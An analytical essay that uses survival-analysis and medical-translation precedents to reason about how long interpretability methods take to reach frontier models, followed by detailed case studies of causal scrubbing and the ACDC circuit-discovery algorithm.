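*Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (Yuen and Musta, 2024) treats the delay as infinite when an event never happens. A single infinite lag makes the average infinite, so interpretability methods have no finite average lag unless every method eventually arrives. The median can still be finite, but only if at least half of the methods eventually arrive. For example, if 60% arrive and their lags are exponentially distributed with a mean of four years, the median lag across all methods is 7.2 years.

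Medical statisticians deal with this using a mixture model, which they developed for diseases that some patients survive for good. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) traces the standard version to papers from 1949 and 1952. Let p be the share of methods that ever arrive, and let F(t) be the proportion of those methods that arrive within t years. Then

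chance that a method arrives within t years = p × F(t)

Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, write the same model in terms of the cases still waiting:

S(t) = (1 − p) + p × S_u(t)

S(t) is the share of methods that have not arrived by time t, and S_u(t) is the same share among methods that will eventually arrive. As t grows, S_u(t) falls to zero and S(t) levels off at 1 − p, the share that never arrives. Some works instead use p for the share that never has the event, so it is worth checking a source's definition before borrowing its number.

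In this model, how long a method takes to arrive, given that it does, depends only on F, while the chance that it arrives within t years depends on both F and p. A single average lag does not separate the two. Someone deciding whether a safety plan can count on a new tool by a certain date needs to know the chance that it arrives by then.

Truncation distorts F, so it affects both answers. Ignoring the methods that never arrive doesn't change F, but it overstates the chance of arrival by a factor of 1/p. The table shows the size of each error in an invented case where all methods are four years old, half will never arrive, and the other half have exponentially distributed lags with a mean of four years. The forecaster in the second column sees only the arrivals, takes their average lag of 1.7 years as the true mean, and assumes that every method arrives.

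| Time since publication | Chance of arrival, judged from arrivals alone | After correcting for truncation | After also allowing for methods that never arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 70% | 39% | 20% |
| 4 years | 91% | 63% | 32% |
| 8 years | 99% | 86% | 43% |

Over two years, truncation causes more of the error. Over eight years, most of it comes from the assumption that every method arrives.

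Counting the non-arrivals but assuming that all of them will eventually arrive causes a different error. In the same invented case, 32 of 100 methods have arrived and 68 have waited four years without arriving. Dividing the total waiting time by the number of arrivals gives a mean of 10.3 years, although the methods that eventually arrive take four years on average. The forecaster would overestimate how long a successful method takes. They would also overestimate how many methods arrive in the long run, predicting 86% within 20 years when the true figure is just under 50%.

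Avoiding this requires an estimate of p, which takes a long period of observation. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain that if a study ends while some slow cases are still to come, researchers can't tell them apart from cases that will never have the event. They illustrate this with a leukaemia trial that followed patients for up to 7.3 years, in which the event was death, relapse or failure of the initial treatment. With the full data, the curve of patients without an event is flat for more than a year at the end, which suggests that most of the remaining patients are out of danger. When they cut the same data off at one year, the curve shows no sign of levelling off.

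Yuen and Musta think it unrealistic to wait until no further event is possible, since some cancers return after 20 years. They consider follow-up long enough if a case that will eventually have the event has only a small chance, such as 1%, of having it after the study ends. With shorter follow-up, the share of cases that have had the event so far underestimates p. Fitting a mixture model to immature data doesn't reliably fix this. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite an analysis of six cancer trials at two dates each, in which early estimates of average survival could differ meaningfully from later ones, in no predictable direction.

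Interpretability is at a similarly early stage. The oldest method known to have arrived dates only from 2016, and many methods are much younger. The share of methods that have arrived so far is a lower limit for p. How far p lies above it depends on how many of the remaining methods eventually arrive, and we can't tell that from their ages alone.

### Early estimates of AIDS incubation

Epidemiologists faced both problems in the 1980s, when they tried to estimate the time from HIV infection to AIDS. Most patients could not say when they had caught the virus, but people infected by a blood transfusion could, so Lui, Lawrence and colleagues (1986) studied them in *A model-based approach for estimating the mean incubation period*. But researchers had been observing the virus for only a short time, and the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) recorded these patients only once they had AIDS. A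 person infected in 1984 would appear in records ending in 1986 only if they fell ill within about two years. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* reanalyses a public version of the CDC data with 295 patients, all diagnosed between 1982 and 1986.

Early estimates of the incubation period of AIDS varied widely. Medley, Anderson and Cox (1987), in *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion*, mention a statistical analysis that gave a mean of 4.5 years, with wide confidence limits, and a rougher study that gave 15 years. Their own analysis gave 8.23 years for people infected between the ages of 5 and 59, 5.50 years for older patients and 1.97 years for children under five.

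Better statistics could not make up for the missing people. In an earlier analysis of the CDC records, Kalbfleisch and Lawless showed that such data cannot be used to estimate reliably how many people had been infected in total, or how long it takes a given percentage of them to develop AIDS. In *Transfusion-associated AIDS cases in Europe* (1991), estimates of the median time to AIDS for adults ranged from 6.5 to 11 years, depending on which standard curve the researchers assumed and whether they included diagnoses from 1988.

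Other researchers started from infected people, including those who were still healthy. Lui, Darrow and Rutherford (1988), in *A model-based estimate of the mean incubation period for AIDS*, used a cohort of 84 homosexual and bisexual men whose year of infection they could work out. Like the mixture model, their analysis separated the share of infected men who would develop AIDS from the time they would take to develop it. They estimated that 99% would develop AIDS, after 7.8 years on average, but the 90% confidence intervals ran from 38% to 100% for the share and from 4.2 to 15 years for the mean. *Incubation period of AIDS in San Francisco* (1989) combined the dates of diagnoses in the city's gay community with relatively good information about when infections had occurred there. It gave a median incubation period of 9.8 years, with less uncertainty than earlier work.

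These studies covered different populations, and some report means while others report medians, so not all of the rise from 4.5 to nearly 10 years comes from correcting for truncation. The confidence intervals are perhaps more instructive for interpretability. Even with 84 people whose infection dates were known, the interval for the share who would ever fall ill ran from about a third to all of them. Only seven interpretability methods are known to have arrived, and their dates are disputed. Adding the methods that never arrived will still leave far too few for a precise estimate of p.

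### Medical discoveries, followed forward and traced back

Medical research is a closer parallel because the delay there runs from a promising result to practical use. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and John Ioannidis studied that delay both forward from the promising result and backward from practical use, each time with different co-authors.

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) followed 101 articles forward from their publication in six major basic science journals between 1979 and 1983. Each article clearly stated that its discovery could lead to a new treatment or a way of preventing disease. By October 2002, 27 of the discoveries had led to at least one published randomised trial, and 19 had led to a trial with a favourable result. Five were licensed for clinical use, and doctors used only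 one of them extensively.

The backward study, published in 2008 and quoted at length in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*, started with treatments that were already prominent. For each one, a study published from 1990 to 2004 had claimed that it worked and had been cited at least 1,000 times. The researchers traced each treatment back to the first article or patent that described how to prepare, isolate or synthesise it. The median delay from that article or patent to the first highly cited study was 24 years, and for the middle half of the treatments it was between 14 and 44 years.

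In the 2003 study, about 5% of promising discoveries had a licence after roughly two decades, but a reader who knew only the 2008 result might expect half to succeed within 24 years. The two studies measure different outcomes, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the 2008 study worked backward from successes, so however careful it was, it could not have shown how many discoveries failed.

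Some of the 96 unlicensed discoveries may only have been delayed, since the forward study ended before 24 years had passed for any of them. But the study also found that discoveries without a published human study after 10 to 12 years were unlikely to get one later. Such evidence helps to separate p from F, and a list of successes doesn't contain it.

The forward study also shows that p depends on what counts as arrival. It is 27% for any randomised trial, 19% for a favourable one, 5% for a licence and 1% for extensive use. Writers pick different figures for different purposes. *How often do highly promising cancer biology discoveries translate into effective treatments?* (Waters and Prasad, 2021) cites the 19% figure. For interpretability, p will likewise be higher if arrival means a run on a frontier model than if it means use in a release assessment.

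The choice of denominator matters just as much. *How to distort 0.004% of the statistics* (Lovell-Badge, 2013) disputes animal rights campaigners' claim that only 0.004% of animal experiments directly benefit human health, and traces it to a commentary on the 2003 study. One success in 101 is about 1%, but 0.004% is one in 25,000, so the claim must rest on a far larger pool than the 101 promising discoveries. Counting every published variant of interpretability methods could give a similarly tiny p, because many of those variants were never meant for large models.

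Discoveries with an industry author moved to clinical testing about eight times as fast as those without one (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). Lags were also short for methods that Anthropic developed and then applied to its own models. Part of the reason may be that companies choose to work on ideas that are already closer to use.

Reaching a frontier model is also weaker evidence of a method's quality than one might expect. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a study of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. The treatments that went on to human trials had reduced brain damage in animals about as much as those that did not. If developers choose interpretability methods similarly, a method used only on small models may explain networks as well as one that has been used on Claude.

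### Biases in the other direction

Some errors make lags look longer rather than shorter, such as tracing a success back to remote precursors. Dating each treatment from the first drug of its wider class raised the median delay in the 2008 study from 24 to 27 years. Dating SAEs from the work on BERT has a much larger effect in the same direction. The method used to search for origins also affects the results. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* reports that one study classed 40% of the research behind major clinical advances as basic, while a later attempt with a revised method found between 2% and 21%.

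People rarely look for the precursors of a method that never reached frontier models. If the lags of successful methods are counted from a distant precursor, while the ages of methods that never arrived are counted from their own first papers, the methods that never arrived will look young by comparison. This inconsistency may mislead a forecaster into thinking they are on schedule. Incomplete disclosure also lengthens some measured lags, most obviously the one for probes.

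Past delays may also be longer than future ones because conditions have improved. A new method can start with the approximations and software that earlier methods had to wait for, and with more computing power and more people. But frontier models have also grown, so a method that could now easily handle the largest model of 2020 may still be far from working on today's largest.

The usual corrections for truncation assume that delays do not change over time. In the European AIDS study, new treatments may have lengthened the incubation period while researchers were measuring it. Interpretability delays would probably shorten instead, and a real shortening is hard to distinguish from the false one that truncation produces. Researchers can check for a real change by comparing methods from different years at the same age, including those that have not arrived. If 20% of older methods and 40%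 of newer ones had arrived within two years of publication, truncation could not explain the difference.

A complete list would still not settle everything, because developers choose which methods to scale up. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examines a related problem in a well-known estimate of how fast the algorithms behind language models improve. Anson Ho and colleagues had made that estimate in 2024 from the computing resources, results and dates of existing models. In Whitfill's simplified version, the fitted equation is

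ln L = constant − β ln D − β_year × (years elapsed)

L is the model's loss and D is the amount of training data. β measures how much additional data helps, and β_year measures how much the passage of time helps when the amount of data is fixed. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year divided by β.

Companies decide how much data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work in small experiments. If those with better algorithms also use more data, the equation attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data, and the estimate of progress is too low. The estimate is too high if better algorithms let companies use less data. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data quantity and algorithm quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

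He tentatively suspects that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress. β was about 0.37 in experiments that held the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in their data, a difference that would make their rate roughly nine times too high. He calls this very much a first pass because the studies differ in other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

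This bias would exist even if no model were missing from the data, and a similar one could affect interpretability. Developers see how a method performs on small models before they decide whether to use computing power to try it on a large one. If they pick the methods that are easiest to scale, the lags of past arrivals will underestimate the delay for the methods they passed over. The lags could overestimate it if developers instead pick methods they urgently need for safety testing, even when these are hard to scale. Finding out which is more common takes evidence about why particular methods were used only on small models, which the dates alone can't provide.

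## Causal scrubbing, a test of explanations by resampling

Causal scrubbing has remained limited to small models, and it is a useful case because its developers publicly explained why they stopped working on it. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* in December 2022. A researcher must start with an explanation of how a network produces some behaviour. Causal scrubbing then tests that explanation and gives a single number for how much of the network's performance the explanation accounts for.

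Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues intended causal scrubbing from the start to help extend interpretability to larger models, subtler behaviour and bigger teams. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer write-up of the same work, they objected that researchers were designing new ablations for every explanation and relying on their own judgement to interpret the results. They wanted something closer to the automatic tests that programmers run on software.

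### From an explanation to a set of permitted swaps

The researcher first draws two diagrams. One shows the network as parts joined by arrows, from input to output. The other, the interpretation, shows a simpler calculation whose steps a person can follow, such as checking whether a number is above 3. The researcher then matches each step of the interpretation to one part of the network. The two diagrams and the matching make up the hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, any unmatched part of the network is unimportant for the behaviour.

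If the hypothesis is right, swapping in certain activations from other inputs should not hurt the network's performance. Suppose a step in the hypothesis checks whether the first number in the input is above 3. The part of the network matched to that step should then work equally well with its activation from an input that begins with 5 or from one that begins with 8. A part that isn't matched to any step can take its activation from any input.

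Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all at once:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset and note its correct answer.
2. Start at the network's output. For each matched part that feeds into it, draw a new input that agrees with the reference input on the value of the corresponding step.
3. Move back to the parts that feed into that part, and draw inputs for them in the same way. These must agree with the input drawn in step 2, not with the original reference.
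4. Continue back to the start of the network. Wherever unmatched parts feed into a matched one, draw one random input and use it for all of them.
5. Compute the network's output from this patchwork of activations and compare it with the correct answer for the reference input.

Chan and colleagues prove that this procedure scrambles the inputs as much as possible while still giving each step of the interpretation its usual combinations of values. That is, it produces the maximum-entropy distribution under this constraint.

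Each swap is an activation patch from a random input, a method Chan and colleagues call resampling ablation. They preferred it to setting a part to zero or to its average because people who claim that a part doesn't matter usually mean that it carries no relevant information about the input. A value from a random input keeps the part's normal range and variation and removes only its connection with the current input. An average may be a value that the part never produces, which can have unpredictable effects on later layers.

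The score compares three losses:

percentage of loss recovered = 100 × (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the untouched network, and L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps. L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs, which makes them unrelated to the network's outputs. A score of 100% means that the swaps left the average loss unchanged. The score can be negative or exceed 100%.

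### An example small enough to work by hand

A simple example is a network that takes two numbers as input, each equally likely to be 2 or 5. Its task is to determine whether at least one number is above 3. Part A outputs 1 if the first number is above 3, and part B does the same for the second. The network outputs yes if either part outputs 1, so it is always right. The loss is the share of wrong answers. Yes is correct for three of the four possible inputs, so shuffling the correct answers across inputs makes the network wrong 2 × ¾ × ¼ = 37.5% of the time.

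Suppose the hypothesis is the true one, and the reference input is (5, 2). The final step of the interpretation is "at least one number is above 3". This is true of (5, 2), so we can draw any other input for which it is true, such as (2, 5). The first number in (2, 5) is not above 3, so for part A we draw an input whose first number is also not above 3, such as (2, 2). The second number is above 3, so for part B we draw an input whose second number is also above 3, such as (5, 5). Part A outputs 0 on (2, 2), part B outputs 1 on (5, 5), and the network outputs yes. This is the correct answer for (5, 2), although neither part received that input.

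| Hypothesis | Wrong answers after scrubbing | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A checks the first number and B checks the second | 0% | 100% |
| A checks the second number and B checks the first | 37.5% | 0% |
| Only A matters, and the answer depends on the first number alone | 25% | 33% |
| The network as a whole checks whether either number is above 3 | 0% | 100% |

The hypothesis with the parts reversed describes a calculation that gives the right answer on every input, but it scores zero because it assigns the steps to the wrong parts. Causal scrubbing is therefore stricter than checking outputs. When we test the hypothesis that only A matters, the answer is still right whenever the first number is 5. When the first number is 2, the answer depends on B, which now receives a random input, so the answer is wrong half the time.

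The table already shows two problems. The last hypothesis gets a perfect score even though it contains no claim about A or B. A network that always answered yes, whatever the input, would be wrong 25% of the time and also score 33%.

### The parenthesis checker

One of the two original studies used a toy model with three layers of two attention heads each. Redwood trained it to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced, like (()()), or unbalanced. It was right on 99.99% of the random strings used for the tests.

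A string of parentheses is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and if the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones as you read from right to left. Redwood had already studied the model by other means and believed it checked both conditions. In Redwood's explanation, a first-layer head computes the share of opening parentheses between each position and the end of the string. Two later heads carry the result of the count check to the output, and another carries the result of the right-to-left check.

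| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads carry the count check, one carries the right-to-left check | 0.52 | 88% |
| The same, but the count check also requires an opening parenthesis at the start | 0.30 | 93% |
| Adding that the count check relies on the first-layer head | 0.55 | 88% |
| Instead adding that the right-to-left check works position by position | 0.97 | 77% |
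| The same, with a better description of where the first-layer head attends | 0.68 | 84% |
| Both additions together, in their best versions | 1.22 | 72% |

Scrubbing showed that the check for an opening parenthesis was an improvement, but the original 88% didn't indicate that anything was missing. Most strings that pass one version of the count check also pass the other, so swapping among them has little effect. Some larger mistakes also lower the score only slightly. When Chan and colleagues replaced the first-layer head's contribution to the count check with its value on a random string, the score fell only from 88% to 84%.

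The position-by-position hypothesis had the opposite problem. It allows a separate swap at each of up to 40 positions, and one sign of failure is enough to make the head that carries the right-to-left check classify the string as unbalanced. If each swap had a 2% chance of introducing a false sign of failure, 40 swaps would introduce at least one 55% of the time. A hypothesis that is nearly right at every position can therefore do badly overall.

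Chan and colleagues also found that making this hypothesis more specific raised its score from 77% to 84%, even though a stronger claim should be harder to satisfy. The more specific version let them draw separate inputs for several components at the same position, and mixing these inputs diluted the false signs of failure. They concluded that the improvement was not legitimate.

The 72% score is lower than a constant guess would get. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a model that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.57, less than half the loss under the complete hypothesis, and would score 87%. Redwood's team later acknowledged that it should have reported this comparison. It argued that the scrubbed network makes very confident predictions, which the loss penalises heavily when they are wrong, and that adjusting its confidence would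 probably put it well ahead of a constant guess. This is plausible, since the scrubbed network was right 82% of the time and always answering "unbalanced" would be right only 74% of the time. But because a model that ignores its input can score 87%, the percentages can't be read as the share of the network that someone has understood.

### Induction in a small language model

The other study, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022), used a small model trained on web text, with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP blocks. An induction head helps a model repeat a sequence it has seen before. Suppose a text contains "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again, the induction head attends to "ley", the token that followed it last time, and raises its score.

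An attention head compares a query computed at the current token with a key computed at each token it can attend to, then copies a value from the tokens whose keys match. In the standard account of induction, the query and the value depend only on the tokens themselves. The key comes from a first-layer head that copies information from each token to the next, so the key at "ley" records that "urs" came before it.

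The model's loss was 0.160 on tokens chosen because induction often helps predict them. When the team gave the two induction heads a different text, the loss rose to 0.213. The score is the share of this 0.053 gap that a hypothesis closes, so it isn't comparable with the parenthesis scores, which used a different baseline.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
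| All first-layer heads contribute, through their average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens also matter for query and key | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads left as they are | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads treated as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adding exceptions for quotation marks and a few common words | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

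The standard account recovered only about a third of what the induction heads contribute. Redwood asked some of the researchers who had written about induction heads to guess the result, and their guesses were roughly right. Specialists apparently already knew that the account was incomplete, and scrubbing measured how incomplete it was.

The version with the highest score, 91%, is not the best explanation, because it leaves four heads untouched and so makes no claim about what they do. The team preferred the more specific version, which scores 86%. The last row comes from Chan and colleagues, who found that the previous-token head behaves unusually around curly quotation marks, after "a" and "an", and at "to" and full stops. Listing such exceptions recovered another three points, though the researchers knew the list was incomplete.

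In every row of the table, the score for all three claims together is within 1.5 percentage points of the product of the separate scores. For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36, and the measured score was 35%. If the same held for longer explanations, 20 claims that each recovered 97% would together recover 54%. Losses accumulated similarly in the parenthesis study, where the loss for the combined hypothesis was almost exactly the sum of the losses for its two halves. Two small studies can't establish a general rule, but the pattern matters for larger models because explaining one would presumably take many more claims than these explanations did.

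### How false explanations pass

Swapping activations can improve a network's performance as well as worsen it, so if a hypothesis leaves out something useful and something harmful, the two errors can cancel and the average loss looks right. Chan and colleagues give the example of an induction head that adds 10 to the correct token's logit, while a second head subtracts 3 and the rest of the network adds 3. A researcher who ignored both smaller effects would wrongly conclude that the induction head accounts for everything.

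They also built a more extreme case, in which the hypothesis supplies information that the network lacks. The network is asked for a bit, 0 or 1, that it cannot work out. On easy questions a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard questions a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always earns 0. The network's best policy is to guess on easy questions and decline hard ones, which earns 0.25 points on average if the two kinds are equally common.

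Now suppose the hypothesis is that the network answers every hard question correctly. Scrubbing may then replace a hard question with any input that has the same hypothesised output. Half the time this is another hard question, which the network does not answer. The other half it is an easy question for which the network's output happens to be the correct bit for the hard one. The scrubbed network therefore averages 5 points on hard questions. It does slightly worse on easy ones, but its overall average rises to about 2.6 points, more than ten times the real network's average.

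This hypothesis is contrived, but less contrived errors can pass too. In 2023, researchers outside Redwood used its code on small calculations they had written themselves, so they knew the correct explanation in advance. Some of the results were encouraging. For a calculation that added four digits in a certain order, they tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. The true order had a loss of zero, and the loss grew as the proposed order differed more from it.

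They then tried a calculation that adds up four numbers and wrongly adds 2 to the total, so its error is always 2. The last number is either 1 or −1, with equal chance. Under the false hypothesis that the calculation ignores the last number, scrubbing may replace it at random. Half the time the number stays the same, and so does the error. In a quarter of cases −1 replaces 1, which cancels the extra 2 and gives an error of zero. In the remaining quarter 1 replaces −1, and the error is 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

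This kind of cancellation can only happen in a network that makes mistakes, because swaps can't improve on a perfect one. The risk is therefore greater on ordinary text, where every language model has a substantial loss, than on a task like balancing parentheses.

Looking at the loss for each input separately would expose the error in this example, and Redwood had begun to do that. But some of what a network does is effectively noise, and Chan and colleagues did not want to reject an explanation of why a network performs well merely because it fails to reproduce the noise. Another proposal, from the discussion that followed, was to choose the permitted swaps that do the most damage instead of choosing at random, which would raise the average error in the example from 2 to 3. Work on parameter decomposition later adopted adversarial ablations of this kind.

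Causal scrubbing also doesn't reward specific hypotheses over vague ones. A hypothesis that says only that part of a network sorts a list will pass no matter which sorting procedure the network uses. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, pointed out that it can distinguish between sorting procedures, because a hypothesis that laid out the steps of one would fail on a network that used another. But a vaguer hypothesis is safer for anyone who wants a high score. Shlegeris also regretted having presented scrubbing as a test of hypotheses. He thought it better to say that scrubbing derives one strong prediction from a hypothesis, and that a failed prediction is a problem for the hypothesis. Under that description, passing shows only that this one prediction came true.

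### The dispute over faithful explanations

A few months after publication, Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. A score near 95% would have inclined him to accept an explanation as basically correct. The explanations he cared about scored well below that, and he couldn't tell whether they were good enough to be useful or too incomplete to be worth anything. He proposed judging an explanation by what people can do with it, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

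He later became more pessimistic. Redwood had also tried the method on the circuit for the John and Mary sentences in GPT-2 Small, with results he described as mediocre. He still considered causal scrubbing sound work and its score the most reasonable measure available, but he thought its main contribution was helping to persuade Redwood to give up interpretability research within months, which he was glad of. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy scale, and nobody was likely to, so measuring faithfulness no longer seemed very important to him.

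Others in the discussion agreed with Shlegeris about the quality of the work but thought he understated its use. Researchers had applied scrubbing to other toy models with reasonable success, including networks that do modular arithmetic, where the existing explanation held up well. One participant asked whether his pessimism also covered circuits with unlabelled parts, such as those found by ACDC, if they were good enough for some practical task. Another replied that Shlegeris probably meant explanations a person could fully understand, and had no firm opinion about unlabelled circuits.

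So part of the disagreement is about what an explanation has to provide. If it must be a complete account in human terms, the evidence favours Shlegeris. Explaining even a two-layer model without MLP blocks required a growing list of exceptions, and the best specific account was still about 11% short. If an explanation only has to locate the parts that matter, the evidence is more mixed, and causal scrubbing may be a stricter test than necessary.

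However, his conclusion that faithfulness matters less doesn't quite follow from his premise. If most explanations are unfaithful, a method that exposes them is valuable to anyone who might otherwise rely on one. His alternative, testing whether an explanation helps with a practical task, covers many of these cases but not all. If the situations that matter can't be tried in advance, a developer may want to know why a model behaves well in testing.

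### What was missing at larger scale

No one appears to have published an application of causal scrubbing to a frontier model. The largest model it is known to have been used on is GPT-2 Small. In 2025, three of the first five entries on LessWrong's *causal scrubbing* topic page were Redwood's own posts from 2022. This is weak evidence, but it fits Shlegeris's judgement that there had been little follow-up. He blamed the difficulty of implementing the method, the poor scores it gives people's explanations, and a research community that wasn't very concerned with checking faithfulness.

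The method has lasted longer in theory than in practice. Geiger (2025) places it, along with activation patching, steering, SAEs and several other techniques, in a common framework called causal abstraction. The framework treats an explanation as a simpler causal model that should respond to interventions in the same way as the network. It includes a formal account of graded faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation is faithful, which Shlegeris had found difficult to handle. But describing causal scrubbing within a wider theory does not apply it to a larger model, so this doesn't count as an arrival for the line of methods.

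A lack of computing power probably did not hold the method back. Each trial of the simplest parenthesis hypothesis required activations from four inputs, and Redwood ran 2,000 trials. Those 8,000 runs of the network are a small job for a company with a frontier model. Detailed hypotheses would need more computation, because every path through the interpretation needs its own input. An interpretation with six layers of ten steps, each connected to every step in the next layer, has a million paths. Superposition makes this worse. Chan and colleagues handle neurons with mixed meanings by rewriting the network so that each meaning has its own component, and they accept that the explanation will then be as large as the rewritten network.

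But those costs arise only for someone with a detailed hypothesis to test, and nobody seems to have had one for a frontier model. Anyone with access to such a model could run the method with a trivial hypothesis, such as that one attention head is unimportant for some task. This would technically count as an arrival at the level of a run, but it would reveal very little. Anthropic's attribution graphs for Claude are closer to a usable hypothesis, but each one describes the model's response to a single prompt. Causal scrubbing needs a hypothesis that covers many inputs, because it works by swapping activations between them.

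Chan and colleagues hoped that computers might eventually search for hypotheses, and more computing power would help with that. But a search for high scores would also find false hypotheses that score well. As a defence, they proposed letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis and checking whether the score changed. This fails when the adversary redraws the network in a form that is mathematically equivalent but can't be combined with the original diagram. The Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, had worked on essentially this problem for some time without solving it. Chan and colleagues also had no settled way to reward specific explanations or to ensure that people could understand the ones a search produced. They suspected that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation.

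These obstacles are conceptual, but they are not the only reasons the method went no further. Redwood's departure removed the people most likely to extend it, and a better-funded or more stubborn group might have gone further with GPT-2 Small. Causal scrubbing first appeared in December 2022, so a count of lags should record it as a non-arrival with a right-censored lag of almost four years.

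## ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits by removing connections

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) searches for an explanation of how a model performs a task, whereas causal scrubbing can only test an explanation that someone already has. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced it in April 2023 in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, after doing part of the work at Redwood Research. ACDC removes a model's connections one at a time and keeps those the model needs for the task. Like causal scrubbing, it has been used only on small models, but faster successors appeared within months, and Anthropic has since traced circuits in Claude with a different method.

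### The graph and the two sets of prompts

Researchers who found circuits by hand had all followed roughly the same steps. They chose a behaviour, some prompts that produce it and a measure of how well the model performs it, and decided how finely to divide the network. Then they ran patching experiments until they had removed every part they could. ACDC automates only the patching. A person still makes the earlier choices and works out what the remaining parts do.

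ACDC treats the network as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLP blocks, the input and the output. An edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output. Later nodes read everything in the residual stream, so a head in layer 1 has edges to nodes in layer 12 as well as layer 2. Most of the experiments also split each head's input into query, key and value, which gives an earlier node three edges to each later head. With this split, GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges.

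A researcher can patch a single edge by replacing an earlier part's contribution to one later part's input, while leaving the other parts' inputs unchanged.

ACDC removes an edge by replacing its activation with the one from a corrupted version of the prompt. In the Greater-Than task, for example, a clean prompt is "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small tends to complete with a number above 17. The corrupted version has a start year ending in 01, so almost any ending would be valid.

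### The test for each edge

The algorithm itself is short:

1. Start with the full graph, G, as the candidate circuit, H.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
3. Take the next node and list the edges that enter it, by default from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones.
4. Remove one of these edges temporarily, which gives a smaller candidate, H_new.
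5. Run H_new on the clean prompts. If its predictions are almost as close to the full model's as those of H were, make the removal permanent. Otherwise put the edge back.
6. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges and then for the remaining nodes, and return the edges that are left.

"Almost as close" has an exact meaning in step 5. ACDC removes the edge if

KL(G‖H_new) − KL(G‖H) < τ

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the full model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the candidate circuit gives it qᵢ, the divergence is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all tokens, averaged over the prompts. It is zero when the two sets match and positive otherwise. The researcher chooses the threshold τ.

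Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the full model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. If removing the first edge changes these probabilities to 75% and 25%, the divergence rises from 0 to 0.007. That increase is below the threshold of 0.0575 that Conmy and colleagues used in one of their main runs, so ACDC leaves the edge out. If the removal instead changes the probabilities to 60% and 40%, the divergence rises to 0.092 and ACDC keeps the edge.

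The threshold τ limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. A thousand removals that each add 0.001 would all pass, and the final circuit would have a divergence of 1. A researcher therefore can't tell from τ how faithful the circuit will be, and has to try several thresholds and compare the results.

Each step amounts to a causal scrubbing test of the simple hypothesis that certain edges carry nothing relevant to the task. Because the hypothesis doesn't specify what the other edges carry, the test takes little compute, but ACDC can only identify the edges in a circuit without explaining what they do.

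### Results on small models

In its best-known run, on the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. All 68 were among the 262 edges researchers had already found by hand, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of the manual circuit. Its circuit still included all five types of component in the researchers' account. For this run, Conmy and colleagues replaced the KL test with a measure specific to the task, the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones.

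On the John and Mary sentences, a run with the KL test found nine attention heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. It missed the heads that make the right answer less likely. Lowering the threshold from 0.0575 to about 0.004 produced a circuit of 443 edges that included those heads, along with several that weren't in the manual circuit. These extra heads could be mistakes by ACDC or omissions from the manual circuit, and the comparison doesn't show which.

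A third test used a four-layer model that fills in variable names in Python documentation. ACDC's circuit had 34 edges and closely resembled the manual one, which had 37. It also showed where to place a head that the original researchers had added later to improve performance. Yet neither circuit could do the task by itself. On average, the right name's logit was 0.48 higher than the wrong one's in the full model, but 1.7 lower in ACDC's circuit and 1.6 lower in the manual one. In a larger ACDC circuit, with 258 edges, the right name's logit was again higher. A match with a circuit that people found is therefore weak evidence that ACDC's circuit is faithful.

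ACDC helped with at least one new finding. Another group used it to study how GPT-2 Small chooses between "he" and "she" after an unfinished sentence such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't". In the circuit, information about the name passed through the word "is", and the group then found matching attention patterns in ordinary runs of the model.

### Sensitivity to the prompts, the metric and the order

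Conmy and colleagues acknowledged how much the results depend on the set-up. They ran ACDC over a range of thresholds and scored how well it separated the edges in the manual circuits from all other edges. A score of 1 is perfect, and random guessing would give about 0.5.
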